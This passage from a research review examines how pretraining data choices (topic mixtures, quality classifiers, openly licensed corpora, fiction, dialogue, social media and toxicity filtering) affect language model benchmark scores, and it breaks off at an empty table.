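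Results from the larger models confirmed that scores on the two tests move in opposite directions. In the table below, ARC-Easy tests school science, and the average covers nine tests.

| Topic mixture | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web corpus as it is | 30.3 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Tuned for MMLU | 32.3 | 70.2 | 52.7 | 68.5 | 52.1 |
| Tuned for HellaSwag | 30.1 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 72.8 | 51.2 |
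| Tuned for both | 31.4 | 70.3 | 56.2 | 72.1 | 53.7 |

Tuning for MMLU raised the MMLU score only from 30.3 to 32.3, but because guessing scores 25, the margin over guessing grew by more than a third. The score on school science rose by 8.0 points, while the HellaSwag score fell by 4.8. A corpus that is only a quarter science can therefore cause a measurable loss of everyday knowledge if the science replaces pages about homes, sport and social life.

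The mixture tuned for both tests is the most useful for judging a science-only corpus. It has almost the same share of science pages as the MMLU mixture, but pages on home, sport and social life make up 20.5% of it, compared with 1.3% of the MMLU mixture. These pages mainly replaced pages on other general subjects, such as health and travel. Adding them made no difference to school science and lowered the MMLU score by 0.9 points, while HellaSwag rose by 3.5 points and PIQA by 3.6. At this scale, the model lost very little academic knowledge when the everyday pages were added.

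The form of the tests may explain some of the effect. Many HellaSwag items come from WikiHow, a site of illustrated instructions, and Wettig and colleagues list WikiHow pages among their examples of tutorials. A model trained on many how-to pages will assign their usual endings a higher probability, whether or not it knows much about housework. Wettig and colleagues also warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise, because they are based on fairly few small runs, and may not suit larger models. In a check on 50 held-out mixtures, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of about 0.9.

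### How a quality classifier chooses pages

Most developers choose web pages with quality classifiers instead of topic labels. These classifiers can shift a corpus towards science even if nobody designed them to favor it, and two well-known ones are examples.

The first is the DataComp-LM classifier, usually shortened to DCLM, whose positive examples were instruction-style answers, mostly by GPT-4, and forum explanations. Li and colleagues trained it with fastText, a simple program that takes no account of what a page means. It breaks the page into single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and training gives each of these *n* pieces a number *s*<sub>j</sub>. The phrase "for example" might get a positive number and "free shipping" a negative one. The classifier averages the numbers, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples:

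$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\right)}}$$

The developer ranked all pages by this probability and kept the top tenth. This step and earlier ones that removed junk and duplicates reduced 240 trillion tokens of raw web text to 3.8 trillion, or about 1.6%.

This simple method works surprisingly well. Models trained on text chosen by the fastText classifier averaged 30.2 across 22 tests, compared with 27.5 without a classifier. Asking a language model whether each page would be helpful gave 28.6. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most gave 26.1, which is worse than no selection. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training text. People presumably look for good writing, and a page can be well written without teaching a model anything these tests measure.

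Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu by selecting pages for educational value. Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, rated a sample of pages, and a much smaller model learned to predict those ratings. Hugging Face used the smaller model to rate the whole collection and kept the pages with the highest ratings. The instruction to look for educational value therefore shapes the entire corpus.

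Wettig and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on their 200 billion tokens, kept the 30 billion that each scored highest, and used their topic and format labels to see what each had kept. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised science and technology from 4.1% of the text to 15.8%, and encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2%. It cut sport from 7.3% to 1.5% and social life from 4.8% to 1.3%. DCLM's classifier only doubled the share of science. It kept more comment sections, games and creative writing than a random sample would, possibly because its positive examples came from chats and a forum. But both classifiers removed at least half of the pages on home and hobbies.

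They then trained a model on each selection. They also tested a combined method, which first set the amount of text from each topic and format according to their mixture for MMLU and HellaSwag, then used the classifier to pick the best pages within each group.

| Selection method | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 30.3 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
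| FineWeb-Edu | 34.3 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 69.9 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu with fixed mixture | 34.2 | 72.2 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 56.2 |
| DCLM | 33.4 | 71.4 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 55.1 |
| DCLM with fixed mixture | 33.8 | 73.4 | 63.1 | 74.3 | 56.1 |

FineWeb-Edu raised the school science score by nearly 10 points, but left the model slightly worse at everyday tasks than one trained on random pages. The fixed mixture more than made up for this loss, raising HellaSwag by 6.5 points and PIQA by 3.4 while leaving MMLU almost unchanged. The better everyday pages among those FineWeb-Edu discards are therefore worth including.

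A further experiment by Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each classifier's benefit comes from changing the subject matter. They copied the proportions of topics and formats that each classifier had produced, but chose the pages within them at random. This achieved 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's success at this scale therefore comes largely from a shift towards science, health and reference articles, while DCLM's classifier does more to separate good pages from bad ones within a subject.

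Both filters made models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Perplexity on a random sample of the corpus was 12.1 for the model trained on random pages, 14.0 for DCLM and 14.7 for FineWeb-Edu. The rise from 12.1 to 14.7 corresponds to an increase in loss of

$$\ln 14.7 - \ln 12.1 \approx 0.19$$

per token. A developer who looked only at the nine test scores would miss this loss. It covers whatever the tests leave out, such as gossip, product descriptions and match reports, and its importance depends on the model's purpose.

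DCLM did better in larger runs. Li and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM's text and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu's. To check that leaked test questions weren't responsible, they removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and trained again, and the score rose slightly. The more explicitly educational corpus did worse on an exam of academic knowledge. However, Li and colleagues built DCLM, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers, because the makers of the two datasets also extracted and cleaned the pages differently.

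Filtered web text didn't remove the need for technical sources either. For their longest run, Li and colleagues added code and mathematical text to make the model more broadly useful, and raised mathematics to 30% of the mixture near the end of training.

How strictly to filter depends partly on how much text is available. Longpre and colleagues applied another classifier to C4, the older web dataset. Dropping the worst 9% of the text improved question answering by 2.5 on average, and by more than 6 on academic and biomedical questions. But the average gain shrank to 0.7 when they dropped 54%. C4 has only about 160 billion tokens, so the strict filter would have left about 74 billion for a run of 185 billion, and each text would have been repeated two or three times. Li and colleagues could keep only the top tenth because they started with far more text. A developer who wants to filter strictly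 for science also needs a large supply of text to start with.

### Whose writing gets through

A classifier that selects text resembling chosen examples will also favor people who write in the style of those examples. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gururangan and others of the filter described for GPT-3, which used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as its models of good text. The filter's scores did not match factual accuracy or literary acclaim, but writing from richer postal districts tended to score higher. Another study they cite, by Dodge and others, found that after filtering, C4 contained little English from American minority communities or from countries such as India and Nigeria.

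These results concern older filters and may not hold for DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, which use different examples. But the problem is likely to be worse for a science-only corpus. Few people publish research, and journals expect them to write in much the same style. A model trained on their papers would get little training on dialects, informal English or the concerns of people outside universities, even if every paper were accurate.

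Filters can also discard scientific text. Longpre and colleagues scored the Pile with the classifier that Google had used for PaLM, which gives high scores to text like Wikipedia and books, and found that papers and code received low scores. Applying it to every source would remove much of the specialist text that a scientific model needs. Yet filtering C4 with the same classifier improved academic and biomedical question answering more than most other categories. A classifier's scores therefore don't reliably show which text helps with a subject, and the only way to find out how a filter affects a model is to train one on the filtered text.

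### A corpus limited by copyright

Another restriction, based on licensing, produced a corpus rich in science almost by accident. Many web pages are under copyright, and their authors have not agreed to their use in training. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Common Pile v0.1* whether developers could do without such text. They collected 8 terabytes of writing that is in the public domain or carries an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose.

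The rule allows a lot of technical and official writing, including open-access research papers, much public code, American government documents, patents, court decisions and parliamentary debates. It also allows Wikipedia, Stack Exchange questions and answers, open textbooks, books published before 1929 and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos, but hardly any personal blogs, shops or commercial news sites. To find openly licensed web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for licence markers. They then checked the thousand largest sites by hand, because an open licence on a page may cover only a photograph and not the text.

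The Common Pile is much broader than a science-only corpus, but it lacks many of the same kinds of text, so it is a useful test of what happens when papers, code and official documents largely replace the general web.

Kandpal and colleagues cleaned and reweighted the collection for training. They trained a separate small model on each large source, gave more weight to sources that produced better models, and let no source repeat more than six times in a run of 1 trillion tokens. A source's size is a poor guide to how much weight it should get. Patents, for example, are the second-largest source, but their wording is repetitive and unlike ordinary English.

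They then compared the openly licensed corpus with others by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each. On MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, the model trained on openly licensed text beat every other model, including one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus. On HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it did clearly worse than models trained on web text.

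Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the large share of scholarly text explains the good scores and a lack of relevant text explains the poor ones. They cite evidence that HellaSwag scores depend mainly on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, which their corpus barely contains. Wettig and colleagues found the same kinds of page in their best mixtures for HellaSwag. The explanation is plausible, but nobody added openly licensed hobby pages to the corpus to see whether the scores would recover.

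The corpus also includes some existing exercises and test-like questions, which could have helped the model, as task examples may have helped Galactica. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by training another model without them. Its scores were nearly the same, except on HellaSwag, where it did worse. The good results on MMLU and ARC therefore don't depend on practice with exam questions, but the exercises may have hidden part of the original model's weakness in everyday knowledge.

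The pattern also held at a much larger scale. Comma v0.1-1T, which has 7 billion parameters, was trained on 1 trillion tokens, about 36 times as many as the small models. It outperformed Llama 1 and other models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests, with a wide lead in programming, but trailed on HellaSwag and PIQA. Training longer on the same mixture evidently doesn't teach a model everyday knowledge that the mixture hardly contains. Similarly, extra training on papers barely improved the chemistry model's PIQA score.

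Kandpal and colleagues trained a second model, Comma v0.1-2T, for twice as long by going through the same mixture about twice, which repeated some sources as many as 16 times. The model was still competitive with Llama 2 and two other models trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly unlicensed text. The researchers think a mixture designed for the longer run would have done better. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma v0.1-2T on most tests, but no openly licensed corpus yet contains enough text for a fair comparison at that scale.

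Comma v0.1-2T did especially well on Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. In the WebOrganizer experiments, the model trained on the mixture tuned for HellaSwag scored lower on Social IQa than the one trained on unsorted web text, even though the mixture had more pages about hobbies and social life. Knowing how to do household jobs and understanding why someone is upset seem to depend on different text, although many benchmark averages count both as common sense.

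## What do fiction, conversation and social media contribute?

A science-only corpus has no novels, chats or tweets, and ordinary benchmarks could easily miss the effect of leaving them out, because short questions with fixed answers don't test whether a model writes dull stories or misreads casual remarks. Most of the evidence on these kinds of text comes from very small models trained on one kind alone, or from already trained models that were then trained further on some of it.

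### Norwegian novels

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers demanded compensation for any use of the publishers' material in training language models. The Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library for evidence on how much such material helps. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 40 billion words of mainly Norwegian web pages, public documents, code and older books. They left out all books and newspapers under publishers' control.

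They then made nine copies of this model and trained each for about 40 billion more tokens on a different selection of the publishers' material. The fiction selection held 117,319 books and 5.3 billion words. They tested every model on 28 tasks, grouped the results into nine skills scored out of 100, and added up the nine scores.

| Skill | Starting model | With newspapers | With non-fiction | With fiction |
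|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 41.2 |
| Summarization | 32.5 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 | 38.9 | 37.3 |
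| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.3 |
| Total | 414.0 | 440.4 | 427.4 | 408.2 |

Fiction lowered the total score by 1.4%, while newspapers raised it by 6.4% and non-fiction by 3.2%. De la Rosa and colleagues describe fiction as the only selection that did harm. But in their detailed results, the model trained on translated books, many of which are probably novels, also scored below the starting model, at 409.5.

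The loss from fiction averages only 0.6 points per skill, and it could be chance because the researchers trained each model only once. The gap between fiction and the other selections is much wider, but it comes from a few skills. Norwegian language and translation account for the entire gap between fiction and newspapers. The Norwegian tests cover comma placement, error correction and idioms, so a model can do badly on them and still have learned a lot from novels.

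The experiment also lacks a copy of the model that received the same amount of extra training on the original mixture. All nine selections lowered the scores for reading comprehension and summarization, so training on a narrow range of data late in the process may have caused those losses regardless of genre. There was also less fiction than non-fiction, and the model made more than twice as many passes through it.

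None of the 28 tasks judges a story, so these tests would have missed any improvement in plot, character or description. The model trained on fiction did have the highest score for variation and readability of any model in the study, but that score only reflects how little a model's text repeats itself, how long its sentences are and how many long words it uses. Short words picked at random from a dictionary would also seldom repeat. De la Rosa and colleagues ask for new tests of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language.

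The study didn't test a model trained without any fiction, since the starting corpus already held nearly 2 billion words of older books. When Longpre and colleagues removed all books from the Pile, question-answering scores fell, so books as a whole seem useful even if adding more novels helped little in the first study.

### Variety in stories

Studies of story writing mostly measure variety, because language models tend to give similar stories in answer to the same request. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* comes closest to testing what creative text adds. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes further training of a base model on a varied collection of creative writing. To restore its ability to follow instructions, the researchers then added back part of what post-training had changed in the ordinary version of the model:

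$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{creative}} + \lambda \, (\theta_{\text{inst}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here θ<sub>base</sub> and θ<sub>inst</sub> are the ordinary model's parameters before and after post-training, θ<sub>creative</sub> is the base model's parameters after further training on creative text, and λ is the proportion of the post-training change to restore. The researchers found that the choice of λ mattered, because it has to bring back instruction-following without losing the variety gained from the creative text. They then used reinforcement learning to encourage more variety.

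Post-training can hide whatever range a model gets from its corpus, so a dull story from a finished assistant is poor evidence about its pretraining data. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports that post-training reduces variation in theme, emotion and style in the fiction that models write. This fits the Norwegian results, where the score for variation and readability fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points in all four models that De la Rosa and colleagues trained further on instructions.

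Later tuning can also widen a model's range, and stories aren't necessarily the best material for it. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), models tuned on general instructions scored higher on average for diversity than models tuned on the same amount of story data. *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* (2026) varied the number of genres in the tuning data from none to 13, then counted how many of several outputs were really different from one another. The count rose steadily with the number of genres.

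These results support using broad data, but they come from models that had already been through general pretraining. A direct test of fiction, which none of these studies ran, would train two matching models from scratch, one with novels and one without, give both the same post-training, and have readers judge their stories without knowing which model wrote them. It remains unclear whether a model pretrained only on journals could learn to write good fiction from a few thousand examples.

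### Learning to take turns

Researchers can study the effect of conversational data by training models from scratch because they use tiny models. Many use the BabyLM corpus, a 100-million-word approximation of the language a child might encounter by the age of ten. It includes speech addressed to children, other transcribed speech, storybooks and Wikipedia.

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) compared five corpora of about 29 million words each by training GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on each corpus. One corpus consisted of recorded talk between children and their caregivers. Another, TinyDialogues, contained conversations that GPT-4 had written about children of different ages. Both kinds of model had about 125 million parameters, but RoBERTa, unlike GPT-2, fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides.

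In the grammar test, the model chooses which of two sentences is correct, so guessing scores 50%. The word-meaning score is the correlation between human and model ratings of how similar two words are.

| Corpus | Grammar, GPT-2 | Word meaning, GPT-2 | Grammar, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech with children | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% |
| Film and TV subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% |
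| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% |

Feng and colleagues' GPT-2 results give little support to their conclusion that conversation seems essential for better grammar. The model trained on Wikipedia did as well as the one trained on speech with children, and the one trained on the varied BabyLM mixture did best. Among the RoBERTa models, the one trained on TinyDialogues, a set of machine-written conversations, was far ahead, but the one trained on real conversations came last. Long, tidy sentences may explain that lead better than conversation does, because utterances in TinyDialogues average about 13 words, compared with 4 in the real conversations.

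They also shuffled the utterances within each conversation, which keeps the words but loses the order of turns. GPT-2's grammar score fell from 78.3% to 77.3% on the recorded speech and barely changed on TinyDialogues. The order of turns therefore contributes little to learning grammar, though these tests don't measure how it affects a model's ability to converse.

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of talk between children and caregivers, split into three-turn exchanges. In one, a child says something is all gone, the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again. They tested the model by pairing a caregiver's remark with the child's real reply and with a random reply of the same length. They dropped pairs in which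 the child repeated the caregiver's words, so the model couldn't succeed by matching vocabulary.

The dialogue model gave the real reply a higher probability 64.3% of the time. A comparison model from the organisers of the BabyLM challenge, trained on the full mixture, did so 58.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the dialogue model's margin over chance was nearly twice as large. But it did worse on grammar, scoring 56% on a standard test where the comparison model scored 72%. The two models differed in more than their data, so other differences may explain part of either gap.

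Padovani and colleagues then trained the model further on 18,000 pairs of replies, teaching it to prefer the real one in each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from 64.3% to 68.4%. This took about 245,000 tokens, far less text than pretraining. When another language model wrote the preferred replies, accuracy rose only to 64.9%. Real children's answers are short and fragmentary, and the machine-written replies evidently didn't teach the model to recognise them. TinyDialogues was the better corpus for word meaning, so machine-written talk may be good for teaching vocabulary but bad for teaching how people speak.

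Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own replies lowered its accuracy on the reply test in all four attempts. None of the later training made a real difference to its grammar.

Preference training worked here on a model that had already learned the form of a conversation. It may be harder with a model that hasn't. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) mentions preliminary work with models trained on the BabyLM corpus and a large collection of informational text for children, mostly news. These models couldn't produce conversations of several turns in the post-training experiments. This was a failed first attempt without a controlled comparison, and larger models may well learn this from corpora with less conversation.

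It seems that post-training could partly teach a science-only assistant to take turns in conversation. This may not extend to informal language, because recognising a toddler's reply is a different skill from following adult slang, recognising sarcasm or writing a relaxed message to a friend. The BabyLM experiments don't test these informal skills, and they use models thousands of times smaller than current assistants.

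### Understanding other people

Fiction and conversation plausibly teach a model social reasoning. In a novel, a character may think a letter is still in the drawer after someone else has taken it. To predict what the character does next, a model has to distinguish the character's belief from the facts. Papers on enzymes contain few situations like this.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) also cites research on children that links hearing words such as "know" and "believe" to learning to reason about other people's thoughts. But it leaves the matching experiment on language models, varying the pretraining text and measuring the effect, to future work. It also discusses an earlier finding that models with instruction training beat children on tests of this reasoning while base models didn't. That earlier study mostly compared models from different families,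 so size or design could explain the difference.

Kandpal and colleagues' Comma model did well on questions about people's motives, though its corpus contained hardly any personal blogs. Parliamentary debates and video transcripts may have helped.

Later training can improve performance on a particular social task. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small, 4-billion-parameter model that was already fairly good at inferring what a negotiating partner wanted, but bad at predicting what the partner would do next. The researchers trained it on examples in which GPT-5.2 worked out the partner's preferences, chose a move and anticipated the response. This improved the model's bargains more than ordinary training examples did. Asking the model to follow the same three steps without this training made it worse.

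It is less certain whether such skills carry over to new situations. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning failed to give small models a general theory of mind. A developer who left text about people out of the corpus might therefore be able to teach negotiation later without giving the model a broad understanding of people. That outcome would suit Kumar and Garrabrant's aims better than those of a developer building an assistant.

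### What viral posts do to a finished model

Most research on training language models on social media tests whether it harms them. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on trivial posts makes models worse at reasoning. They used posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk posts in two ways.

The first definition counted a post as junk, regardless of its meaning, if it was shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares in total. The comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no likes, replies or shares. For the second definition, GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they contained content such as conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about an enviable lifestyle. Its labels matched human judges' labels 76% of the time.

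Xing and colleagues continued next-token training of four finished models on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, for three passes. They varied the share of junk posts from none to all while keeping the total the same. They then gave each model brief instruction training so that it could still answer questions in the required form.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, the most affected model, with junk defined by length and popularity. The model answered ARC-Challenge's school science questions after reasoning step by step. RULER tests whether it can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench measures how much it complies with harmful requests, so a lower score is better. The psychopathy score comes from multiple-choice questions about how to behave in various situations.

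| Share of junk | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |

Reasoning got steadily worse as the share of junk rose. The model's most common failure was to answer without reasoning first, which is consistent with training on one-line posts. Length doesn't fully explain the decline, though. When the researchers tested popularity and length separately, popular posts harmed reasoning more than short ones did, while short posts did more harm on RULER and AdvBench.

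Junk in the second sense did less harm. Training only on this junk lowered the ARC-Challenge score to 67.7, compared with 76.6 for training on good posts, but replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts removed the difference.

The personality result is the least reliable. Psychopathy rose from 2.2 to 39.7 when the model was trained only on the comparison posts, which were long and unpopular, so much of the change was not caused by junk. The score was also lower with half junk than with none. Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, scored 1.1 after training on pure junk and 0.3 after training on the comparison posts. The smaller Qwen 3 4B's score fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after training on pure junk. But reasoning scores were lower with junk than with comparison posts in all four models, by about 4 to 15 points.

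Xing and colleagues tried to repair Llama with up to 50,000 instruction examples, ten times the original amount, and separately with up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The instruction examples worked better, but even the best results left gaps of 17.3 points on ARC-Challenge, down from 20, and 9 points on RULER, down from about 23. Detailed criticism from GPT-4o-mini got the damaged model to resume reasoning before answering, but the critic also pointed out mistakes in facts and logic, so the model did not recover entirely on its own. These repairs were small by pretraining standards, and training on more good text might have achieved more.

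### From further training to pretraining

Training a model on posts alone at the end is very different from mixing them with everything else, so a result like this is weak evidence for keeping social media out of a corpus. In the weighted sum that makes up the training loss, posts had a weight of one during the experiment and every other kind of text had a weight of zero, so nothing penalised the model for becoming brief everywhere. If posts make up 1% of a broad corpus, training also rewards the model for predicting long proofs and careful explanations, and it can learn to be brief only where the context looks like a tweet.

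The damage also depends partly on how much each step of the late training adjusts the parameters. With adjustments ten times smaller, the gap between junk and comparison posts on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. On ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning, the gap hardly changed, from 4.6 points to 4.1, so some of the damage seems to come from the posts themselves.

Two other comparisons help separate the effect of Twitter text from the effect of late training in general. Llama scored 66.6 on ARC-Challenge with step-by-step reasoning after the same amount of ordinary web text, and 66.8 after a random sample of posts. Ordinary Twitter text was therefore no worse than web pages for this kind of reasoning, but the model scored lower on RULER after Twitter text (76.4) than after web text (90.3). The original comparison posts were unusually long, which makes junk look worse than it would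 compared with a typical sample.

The experiment shows that two streams of text of equal size can change the same model in different ways, which should interest developers who update finished models with fresh web text. It can't show whether a model pretrained without posts would reason better, and Xing and colleagues say they didn't aim to simulate pretraining from scratch. The Norwegian comparison of fiction and non-fiction has the same limitation. Testing the effect of leaving such text out of pretraining would take an ablation like Longpre and colleagues'.

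Xing and colleagues also looked only for harm. Their tests don't cover slang, casual conversation or knowledge of what people talk about, which are the most likely benefits of social media. Twitter also isn't representative of all social media. As Xing and colleagues point out, Reddit threads often contain longer arguments and explanations. A rule against all social media would exclude the Reddit explanations that helped Li and colleagues find good training text.

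## Does removing toxic text make a model better behaved?

Developers often leave out forum and social media text because so much of it is abusive. A milder policy is to keep these sources and delete only the documents that a toxicity classifier flags. Training a model on fewer insults should make it produce fewer. But good behaviour also depends on recognising abuse, for instance when a model moderates a forum or a user wants help harassing someone. Models learn to produce abuse and to recognise it from much the same text, and filters tend to weaken both abilities.

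### Writing abuse and recognising it

Longpre and colleagues measured the two abilities separately in 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on a differently filtered copy of C4. They scored every document with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums. The score, which goes up to 1, estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. They removed every document that scored above a threshold, so a lower threshold means a stricter filter.

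To test how much toxic text each model produced, the researchers gave it the beginnings of texts and used Perspective to score its continuations. To test how well it recognized toxic text, they trained it further on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and then tested it on new ones. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4. The last two columns are average percentage changes over several tests.

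| Documents removed from C4 | Text left | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2% | −52.1% |

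Filtering clearly reduced toxic output, but it didn't come close to eliminating it. When a beginning was already toxic, the original model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts 84.6% of the time. The strictest filter lowered this to 55.0%. If each attempt is toxic with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one toxic}) = 1 - (1-q)^{25}$$

and *q* fell from about 7% to about 3%. This is only a rough conversion, because some beginnings are much more provocative than others.

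The model trained on the least toxic data was also the worst at recognising toxicity. Most of the loss came from DynaHate, a collection of hateful messages written to fool classifiers. The score fell from 89.0 to 82.1 on one DynaHate set and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the other, where guessing would score 50. The model lost less than 2 points on the other two collections. All the models had received the same training on labelled examples, but it did not make up for what was missing from the corpus.

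The kind of text the toxicity filters removed seems to have mattered more than the amount. Longpre and colleagues suggest that question answering may have suffered because the filtered models had less text to learn from. But the strictest setting of their quality filter removed more of C4 than any toxicity filter did, and it slightly improved question answering and raised recognition by 1.8%.

The quality filter also raised toxic output, by 7% to 11%. One reason may be that it tends to keep text like books, which had the most profane and sexual content of any domain in the Pile. This can't be the full explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic output, by 9.7%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by an average of about 4.5% on toxic output. Using the other set as the baseline, the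 increase from quality filtering would be 3% to 6%.

The same uncertainty affects the experiments that removed whole domains from the Pile. Toxic output fell by 6.2% without books, by 5.2% without OpenWeb and by 2.1% without Common Crawl, and it rose by 4.2% without Wikipedia. Recognition fell by 1.3% to 1.9% in the first three cases. The pattern makes sense, since books and web pages contain most of the text that Perspective scores as toxic. But Wikipedia is such a small part of the Pile that the rise may be due to chance.

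Toxic output fell by 1.2% when academic papers were removed from the training data and by 0.2% when biomedical papers were removed. Adding papers to a broad corpus therefore probably does little to reduce toxic output, since if papers helped by diluting abusive text, removing them should have increased it. A science-only corpus would have to work by leaving abusive text out, and Galactica's low toxicity suggests that it can.

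### Checking the output instead

A developer could also leave the training data unfiltered and check the model's output instead. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) compared this with filtering the training data, using models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4. The model trained on all the text wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 87% of toxic prompts. Training on only the 22% of documents that passed the strictest filter lowered this to 41%.

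They then added a separate classifier to the unfiltered model. For each prompt, the model wrote up to four continuations, and the program returned the first one the classifier rated almost certainly harmless. If none passed, it returned the one rated least toxic. This lowered the figure to 31%, so checking the output worked better than removing 78% of the corpus. Using both methods lowered it to 8%.

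Human raters agreed that these methods made the models less toxic. But when strong methods had been used, the raters often disagreed with Perspective about the continuations it still scored as highly toxic, so some of the remaining high scores were false alarms. Another weakness of an output check is that anyone who can run the model on their own computer can leave it out, whereas filtering the corpus changes the model itself.

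### Adding abuse on purpose

If filtering weakens a model's ability to recognise toxicity, adding toxic text might strengthen it, and a model that recognises toxicity well might be easier to keep from producing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive discussion. The proportion of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice.

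Their reasoning concerns how models store concepts. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity may correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. There are more concepts than dimensions, so directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

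Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is a vector of length one in the concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if this vector is at right angles to every other concept's vector and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity overlapped heavily with medical vocabulary, for example, suppressing toxicity would also damage the model's medical writing.

The researchers first trained toy models to fit 12 artificial sequences into four dimensions. Sequences that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, meaning that the model's representations of them overlapped with those of other sequences. Entanglement fell as the sequences became more common. For the larger models, the researchers instead trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of single components of the model. On average, probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model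 trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, and more of them were highly accurate. This suggests that the model had a clearer concept of toxicity, but it doesn't show that the concept overlapped less with others.

The practical test was steering, which shifts the activity of 30 components away from toxicity while the model writes. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and ToxiGen's toxic prompts target minority groups. The loss is measured on ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

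| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
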